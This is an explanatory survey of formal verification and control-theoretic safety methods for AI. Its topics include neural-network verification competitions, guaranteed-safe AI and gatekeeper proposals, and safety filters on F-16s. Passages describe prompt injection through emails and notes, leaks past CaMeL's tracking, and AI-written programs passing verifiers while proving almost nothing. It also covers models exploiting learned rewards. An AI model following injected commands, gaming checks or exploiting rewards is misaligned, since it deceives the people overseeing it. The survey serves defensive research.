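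### The 2026 results

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems.

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, and PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. Stanley Bak's team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Vibecheck received no penalties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN received one, on the soundness benchmark its own team designed.

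A tool with no penalties may still have reported false proofs, because the organisers usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 problems about vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most of the problems with easily found counterexamples. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or it may have a bug, and the competition results aren't enough to determine which. Its ten penalties on other benchmarks are a reason for caution.

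### What network size does and does not show

The largest network in the competition has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
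| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 is an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Some of the 18 verification problems that use it allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to the whole image. If few pixels can change, and only slightly, most ReLUs stay on or off throughout and behave like linear units, so the verifier has to consider only the ones that might switch. A result on VGG-16 therefore doesn't mean that a tool can verify arbitrary properties of a network that large.

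The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but they are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Transformers multiply varying quantities and use other operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The designers also left out the easiest problems, so 123 of 200 understates what the tool can do with these networks. Even so, the largest language models have millions of times as many parameters.

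The input sets can also be very small. One benchmark covers the images a robot's camera would see if the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is much less than a real robot's camera shakes. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 problems.

### Certified accuracy

Developers can train a classifier to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the label.

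Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of these photographs correctly. One robust classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8 levels, which are still hard to see, the figures for another classifier were about 57% and 35%.

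A wider version of the classifier for small changes labelled more images correctly (85.4%), but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, even with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, so the wider network may be more robust than its certified accuracy indicates.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty to handle much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. The software adds random noise to every pixel value in many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the label with the most votes. A small change to the original image barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. An earlier form of the proof came directly from differential privacy.

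Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning label has a probability p of more than one half. The label then stays the same for any change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives R = 0.64.

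The proof does not depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for any size or design. But the software has to estimate p from a sample. With 100,000 noisy copies, for example, it can calculate a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is false. The certificate also covers the result of the vote, not the original network, so a product would have to classify many noisy copies of each image. And it shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

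On the ImageNet test, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of size 0.5. A change of that size could shift a single pixel value by half its range, or shift each of the 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by only about a third of a brightness level. The certificate doesn't cover larger everyday changes, such as a new camera angle or different lighting.

### Use in engineering and aviation

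MathWorks has supported α,β-CROWN in MATLAB since R2026a. Engineers can load a network from common file formats and check its robustness without writing their own verifier. The ACAS Xu tutorial is one step in a longer example that ends with deploying the networks. MathWorks also helped fund the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark with three networks that predict how much working life a mechanical part has left. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Some properties require that small errors in the sensor readings not change the prediction much, or that the prediction move in the expected direction as a reading changes. Others require the prediction to fall in a certain range when the readings are within set limits. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in 2026. On another Collins benchmark, which uses a network with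 1.8 million parameters, four tools found counterexamples to all six properties.

Kaulen and colleagues report that Collins took part because manufacturers need strong evidence before aviation authorities will approve a safety-critical product. In 2023 Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, on how such proofs could contribute to that evidence. This shows that a regulator takes the method seriously, but the report is a study and does not require manufacturers to use it.

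There is little published evidence from real products. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and listed poor scaling to large models and limited real-world validation among the main gaps.

### Why "harmless" is not a range of outputs

To formally verify that a language model is harmless, an engineer would have to define harmful outputs as exactly as a collision-avoidance rule defines a bad turn. The network's immediate output is a list of probabilities for the next token, and no limits on those probabilities separate harmful text from harmless text. For example, "Add the second liquid slowly" could come from a recipe for mayonnaise or for an explosive. Whether a reply does harm also depends on who reads it and what they do next.

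An engineer could train a second network to score how harmful a reply is, then try to prove that the score always stays low. The proof would apply only to the score, so any kind of harm that the second network failed to recognise would still get through.

Image classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a cat, so researchers prove only that the label stays the same when a particular photograph is changed slightly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls such conditions "properties" instead of "specifications".

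The competition's benchmark closest to chatbot safety is safeNLP. One of its two small networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions that need care. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The verifier then tries to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the right label.

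In 2026 the two leading tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Many of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, since a box also contains points that no sentence produces. The proofs also don't cover new phrasings of the question that fall outside the box. Even a perfect classifier would only recognise the question, which doesn't guarantee that the chatbot would answer it truthfully.

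Verification may still become feasible for larger networks. For example, NeuralSAT's developers published work in 2026 on calculating bounds for large GPT models. Being able to verify larger networks would help with properties people can already state, but it would not supply a definition of harm.

Researchers in the field can reply that small networks matter too. The competition includes networks that steer a taxiing aircraft, predict settings for a power grid and detect malware. Others control drones, and for these the tools check the stability conditions explained in the section on control theory. A mistake by such a controller could injure people, and its inputs and outputs are often physical quantities for which engineers can write exact limits. A small verified network could also screen what goes into a larger system, as safeNLP proposes. The reply is convincing for machines with a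 narrow task, but it offers little help with the risks of frontier models.

### Level of use and evidence of benefit

Formal verification of neural networks is on the third step of the scale of use (part of a product or decision) because MathWorks ships tools for it to engineers. It only just qualifies, since no manufacturer has publicly documented relying on such a proof to get a product approved. Randomised smoothing is on the second step at most.

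The evidence of benefit is weak. The tools find real violations, including the 47 in the ACAS Xu problems, and prove properties that testing cannot establish. But no published study compares accidents or failures with and without verification, and there is no well-documented case in which a proof or counterexample changed the design of a product in use.

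## Formal verification of the software around a model

A language model needs ordinary software to do anything beyond producing text. One program runs the code it writes, another sends its emails, and a list of permissions determines which files it can open. Engineers write this software in languages with exact meanings, so they can prove how it will behave, even though nobody can define "harmless" as a range of network outputs. They try to prove that the software stays within stated limits whatever text the network produces, without proving anything about the network itself.

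### One program and its proof

This program finds the largest number in a list. It is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
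    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the assumption that the list contains at least one number. The two "ensures" lines are the specification: no number in the list is larger than the answer, m, and m is in the list. Without the last condition, a program could return a number larger than any in the list and still pass.

For the list 5, 3, 7, m starts at 5, stays at 5 after the comparison with 3, and becomes 7. A tester would try such lists one by one. Dafny covers lists of every length by using the "invariant" lines, which state facts that must hold before and after each pass through the loop. It turns the program into logical formulas and has an automated solver look for any situation in which the invariants hold before a pass but fail after it. If there is no such situation, and the invariants hold at the start, they hold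 after every pass. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so the invariant about the first k numbers covers the whole list.

A solver finds the proof itself, but it can run out of time on harder programs, and the programmer then has to add hints. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written programs, contrasts solver-based tools with proof assistants like Lean. In Lean, a person or an AI model supplies the steps of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Lean also has a large library of existing mathematics to build on.

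Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it took years. The checker for Metamath, another proof system, is about 300 lines of Python. A proof that passes is therefore equally good whether or not its author is trustworthy.

### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed using this fact to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Their plan has five premises:

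1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.
2. People can let an untrusted AI write both a program and its proof, as long as the AI does not write the checker.
3. The powerful programs that people deploy will mostly not be neural networks. Networks are good at learning, but once one has learned something, AI tools can rewrite it as ordinary code.
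4. Critical hardware, such as AI chips, drones and DNA synthesisers, will refuse to run a program that has no proof of compliance.
5. People will decide on the specifications, with help from AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof can guarantee control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every possible case has a proof, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. But a proof can exist and be far too long for anyone to find, so a system that nobody has proved safe may still be safe. The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the system, and the real system may differ.

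### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a broader version with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's output. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification or its probability of failing to do so is within a given limit.

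The difficulty varies widely with the task. One of their examples is an AI that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification is that both versions behave identically and that the new one lacks certain security flaws, and the world model has to cover only the permitted inputs and the attacker's abilities. Another example, an AI that diagnoses diseases, needs a model of the human body.

Even a plan with a perfect proof can violate its specification if the world model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has approved for n steps meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

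### Is the world too complex to model?

Andrew Dickson objects to these proposals, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. A prediction also needs initial conditions, such as the exact state of a person's cells, which nobody can measure in enough detail.

Omohundro replied that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have formal models and safe design rules for their own fields. He added that people can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify whatever they are given. This is a good answer for locks, chips and firewalls, whose designers choose every part, but not for the human body, which nobody designed. Even complete laws of physics would not supply the initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on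 facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone.

Defenders of world models also answer the charge of complexity by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that it makes explicit the assumptions about the world on which every safety method depends. They further argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This last reply is weak because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan.

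### Can verified systems compete?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One objection in the talk is that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools, and the results on network outputs in the previous section support this. Another is that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

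The talk's main example is the proposal that DNA synthesisers should require proof that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a narrower requirement, that a synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic, but it doesn't protect against unlisted pathogens.

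Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that hand-written or extracted code will match machine learning at what it does best. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because a trained network is only one way to run a calculation. But they admit that turning a network's knowledge into code may require human-level AI, by which time it could be too late. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks, so the critics have been right on this point so far.

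### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

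In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs, and later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

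Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and puts cybersecurity first. One candidate for a demonstration is a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. HACMS, a US military research programme, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

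The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its results. Its technical assumption, that AI would become good at formal proof, proved correct sooner than expected. Its political assumption did not hold, and the programme now concentrates on protecting other systems from attack instead of placing a gatekeeper around AI.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that puts the same tools to a much more modest use. A company supplies a document such as its leave policy, and a language model translates it into logical rules, as *VERAFI* (2025) describes. The service then tests a chatbot's answers against the rules. Suppose the policy grants parental leave after 12 months of employment. If the chatbot tells an employee who has worked for 8 months that they qualify, a solver will detect that the rule, the fact and the answer can't all be true.

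AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". "Up to" makes this a best case. The number of wrong answers that get through matters more for safety, because a checker that approved everything would detect 100% of correct responses and still let every wrong one through.

The solver reasons exactly, but the translation into logic can introduce errors. In June 2026 Amazon added tools for repairing faulty policies and reducing ambiguous translations, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the checks return findings without blocking anything, so the customer's software must either show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for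 clarification.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that an answer can also pass a logical check and still mislead. "Some of the patients recovered" is logically true if all of them did, but most readers would conclude that some did not.

### CaMeL and untrusted text

An AI agent that reads emails and web pages can mistake text in them for instructions. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in that text. Filters that look for suspicious text can't guarantee that they will catch every attack, because an attacker can keep rewording the command.

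Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), separates an agent's plan from the text the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. One model sees only this request and writes a short program with those steps. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary but can't use tools. A command hidden in the notes might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

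Hidden text could still corrupt data the program uses, such as an email address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before every action. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning these policies on halves CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks. It also describes ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's tracking, and notes that CaMeL has no general proof of security. The paper's own system has such a proof, checked in Lean, which covers the program that calls the model. With its protections always on, this system completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem concerns flows of information, which is not quite the same as success or failure on a benchmark,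 as the two failures show.

CaMeL's protection also doesn't carry over automatically to teams of agents. One agent can pass on untrusted text as part of a request, and the next agent will treat the request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. In their tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. An attacker who knew about this gap would probably do better than 0.2%. The fix made the agents somewhat less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

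*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each action just before it happens against what the user's request authorises. Usefulness fell by at most three percentage points across eight benchmarks. But the tested version can restore some actions that the fully certified version would block, so the proof and the benchmark results apply to different configurations.

### Proofs written by AI

People had to work out the proofs for seL4, but AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 43 software projects that the team had translated into Lean from real code. The agents had to write 743 functions and prove that the functions met 2,705 specifications.

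The best agent fully completed 27 of the 43 projects, and ten of the others were not fully completed by any agent. The agents tended to work on specifications one at a time, but the harder projects needed a shared library of intermediate results. The agents could also replace a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct, an advantage that people verifying existing software often lack.

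Few direct cost comparisons exist, but computers now do part of the work that once took specialists years. The saving is smaller for software already in use, because someone has to show that the proof applies to the code that runs. *AutoSpec* (2026) does this by translating existing Rust programs into Lean mechanically rather than with a language model, which might change their meaning.

### What the proofs are about

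A verifier can accept most programs while proving little about them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write solutions to standard programming problems using an existing method based on Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" line, so Dafny had checked basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, but not that the answer was right. Only 1.9% had a condition tied to a separately defined specification.

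Requiring such a condition helps, but the condition can be too weak. If the specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 will pass, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties the proof to a specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

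Proofs that take little effort to produce can expose some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong, which revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. Such proofs can't reveal that a consistent specification is incomplete. One of their examples requires a new bank account to start with a balance of zero. On its own, that rule would allow a program that also emptied every other account, so the team gave each function several overlapping specifications.

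AI can also write the specifications. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into a specification, then writes a checker and proves that it matches the specification. If the model translates the policy incorrectly, the specification and the checker can contain the same error, and the proof will still succeed.

A more promising use of AI is to help people see what a specification permits. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that describes in plain terms which requests a set of access rules allows. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy from 39% to 93%. AI can make specifications easier to write and review, but someone still has to decide what the software should do.

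### Level of use and evidence of benefit

Formal verification of the software around a model is on the third step of the scale of use, part of a product or decision, because Amazon sells its automated reasoning checks. CaMeL and similar systems are on the first step because researchers have tested them, but no product is publicly known to rely on them. Guaranteed safe AI, as a complete system for controlling powerful AI, is also on the first step.

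Evidence of benefit is moderate for verified code and weak for the rest. Verified components withstood determined attackers in HACMS, although that programme predates today's AI agents. CaMeL and similar designs sharply reduce successful attacks on benchmarks, but nobody has published a comparison of real incidents with and without them. For Amazon's checks, the main public evidence is the company's own accuracy figure.

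## Control theory: safety filters, constrained training and the KL penalty

Control engineers have long used safety filters, which override a controller's command only when it would lead to an accident. Machine learning has also taken two training methods from control theory. Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm, and the KL penalty penalizes large changes from a language model's starting point.

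### Control barrier functions

A safety filter needs a number that measures how much room a machine has left before an accident. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) call this number h in *Control Barrier Functions*. It depends on the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and the machine is within its limits when h is zero or more.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a machine stays within its limits if h never falls when it is at zero. But a filter that acted only at that point would let a robot race up to a wall and then demand an instant stop. The modern condition applies everywhere:

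dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero. If every state has at least one available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

Suppose a robot is 12 m from a wall and has to stay at least 2 m away. Then h is the distance minus 2, or 10. If the robot approaches at a speed of v, h falls by v metres per second. With α = 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5 × 10, so the robot may approach at 5 m/s at most. At 6 m from the wall, h is 4 and the limit is 2 m/s. If the robot always moves at the limit, h shrinks by about 39% each second but never reaches zero, so the robot stays more than 2 m from the wall.

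The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested. It leaves a request for 3 m/s unchanged. If the controller requests 8 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 5 m/s and keeps the sideways speed. In symbols, it finds the command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² while satisfying the condition on h, where u_des is the requested command. For many machines this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the approach with cars in mind.

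The proof works for any controller, including a neural network of any size, but it depends on accurate equations for the machine. The example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. On a slippery floor where it can slow by only 1 m/s each second, a robot moving at 5 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall 12 m away even if it brakes immediately.

### Run-time assurance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) counts a state as safe only if the machine can stay within its limits from then on. Its example of an unsafe state is a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. Engineers often allow for weak brakes by designing the emergency manoeuvre first.

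A run-time assurance system monitors the main controller and has a trusted backup, such as full braking. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the simplest type, the Simplex filter, which predicts the machine's next state under the main controller's command, passes the command on if that state is safe, and otherwise uses the backup.

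On the slippery floor, a robot moving at 4 m/s needs 8 m to stop. If it receives a new command every 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.4 m between commands. The filter can therefore let it continue at that speed while h is at least 8.4 m, and must make it brake once h is below that.

Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which are usually much simpler than the main controller. They can also retrain the main controller without repeating the verification. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a filter.

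### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The best evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on the F-16 fighter. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment before a predicted crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

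In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The count comes from one of the system's developers, but each case involves a particular aircraft, and in a case like the one in 2016 there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Air Combat Command reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure before the system entered service, and that one analyst estimated every dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision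 Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The confirmed rescues are stronger evidence than this projection.

Militaries are still adopting the system. Israel will install it on its F-16s under a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to put it on two aircraft types.

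These rescues show that the filter works, but since all of them involved human pilots, we can't infer from them how often a neural network would need rescuing.

### From test pilots to learned controllers

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that intervenes more gradually on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Its backup maneuver is a level 180-degree turn. The filter keeps simulating that turn from the aircraft's current state, and the closer the simulated path comes to a limit, the more the filter mixes the backup's commands into the pilot's.

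Over five flights in September 2024, test pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The filter passed all 14 tests, and Singletary and colleagues believe that this was the first use of barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. The measured g-force did exceed its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model assumed. That model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The aircraft also bounced slightly when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. (Singletary runs a company that develops such filters, but the US Air Force Test Pilot School took part in the tests.)

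In earlier tests, a similar filter brought a small quadrotor drone, also flown by a human, to a stop from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence.

Work with learned controllers is at an earlier stage. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a safety filter with a controller that keeps learning while it flies a small aeroplane. The aeroplane stayed within its flight limits, but the design had to prevent harmful interactions between the learning and the filter. A learning controller can adapt to the filter's corrections as if the aircraft's own behaviour had changed.

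Researchers can also use a filter during training, which they call shielding. Without it, a robot that learns by trial and error would have to crash before it could learn to avoid crashing. But a controller that never crashes gets little feedback against issuing dangerous commands, so the developer has to penalise those commands or keep the shield in place after training.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, object that barrier functions rely on explicit assumptions about the environment. They note that nobody has proved a self-driving car safe in every situation, and would rather prove that the failure rate is below a set threshold. The objection is strong for cars on a busy street, because no equation describes what other drivers will do, but it matters less for aircraft avoiding the ground, because the terrain is fixed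 and mapped.

### Lyapunov functions and neural certificates

Engineers use barrier functions to prove that a machine stays out of danger, and an older tool, Lyapunov functions, to prove that it settles at its target. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and its value keeps falling until the machine reaches the target.

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) uses an oven as an example. The controller sets the heater to the level that would eventually hold the oven at 200°F, and V is the gap between the current temperature and 200°F. If the gap shrinks by a tenth each minute, an oven that starts at 70°F has a gap of 130 degrees, then 117, then about 105. V keeps falling, so the oven approaches 200°F and stays there.

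For a drone with a learned controller, researchers may be unable to write down a suitable V or h by hand, but they can train a second neural network, a "neural certificate", to supply it. They search for states in which the certificate violates its conditions, add those states to the training data and repeat. Finally, they run a verifier of the kind used for other neural networks to try to prove that the conditions hold throughout a range of states. Without this last step, they know only that the certificate fits the states they tried.

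### Verified neural controllers in 2026

Researchers can also try to prove that a machine is safe when a neural network controls it without a filter. This is harder than verifying the network alone, because each command changes the network's next input. The tools calculate, one step at a time, a region that contains every state the machine could reach. The region is always slightly too large, and the excess can grow from step to step until the region is useless.

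Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 problems of this kind. Four of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | Property to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows down | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | It settles at its target height within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it and one could not |
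| Simple aeroplane | Its angles and sideways position stay within limits for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | Its speed stays under a limit for 40 seconds | No tool settled it |

The docking controller appears to work in simulations, but JuliaReach, one of the tools, could prove that it works only after the range of starting speeds was halved. For the quadrotor, the range of each starting value had to be cut to a hundredth.

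A small difference in assumptions can reverse a verification result. On a pendulum problem, three tools proved that a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds meets its specification. The fourth tool, immrax, used a model in which the controller reacts continuously, and found a violation.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The report includes two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle, one trained on individual states and the other on sets of possible states. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

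None of the networks has more than a thousand units, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. This helps explain the appeal of filters, whose proofs get no harder as the network grows.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the results and making high-scoring actions more likely. Chatbot developers want answers that are helpful and harmless, but these aims can conflict. A chatbot that refuses every request does no direct harm but is useless. Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score works only if the developer finds the right weight for each.

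Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one score and sets a limit on the other. The model should earn the highest average reward it can while its average cost stays at or below a limit d. A Lagrange multiplier, λ (lambda), combines the two into a single quantity to maximise:

reward − λ × (cost − d)

λ acts as a price on harm. Training alternates between improving the model at the current price and adjusting the price:

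new λ = λ + η × (cost − d), or zero if that is negative

The method adjusts λ much as a thermostat adjusts heating. Suppose a harmful answer counts as 1, any other answer counts as 0, and the limit is 2% harmful answers. λ starts at 1, and the step size, η, is 10. If 7% of answers are harmful, λ rises by 10 × (0.07 − 0.02) = 0.5 to 1.5, so the next round of training penalises harm more heavily. If the share later drops to 1%, λ falls by 0.1.

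In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this to a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward. They had people compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a separate model to predict each judgement. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, fell from over half to under 3% on their test questions. Human raters also found the answers more helpful. Alpaca had little protection to begin with, so a commercial chatbot would have had less room to improve.

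*Safe RLHF* limits the average cost of a model's answers, which is much weaker than a barrier function's limit, which must hold at every moment. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, so several very safe answers can offset one dangerous answer. A stricter limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The cost also comes from a learned model, which can score a harmful answer as harmless. And even if the average is within the limit on the training questions, it may exceed the limit on questions an attacker would choose.

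Developers also have simpler options. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, with separate scores for safety and helpfulness too, but used a fixed rule to choose between them. The safety score applied if the prompt was risky or the safety score was low, and the helpfulness score applied otherwise. A developer who can adjust such rules between training runs may see little need for a penalty weight that adjusts automatically.

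### The KL penalty

When a model trains against a learned reward, it can find answers that score highly without being good. The KL penalty discourages this by charging the model for moving away from a reference, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The model maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under π than under π₀, and average this over the answers that π gives.

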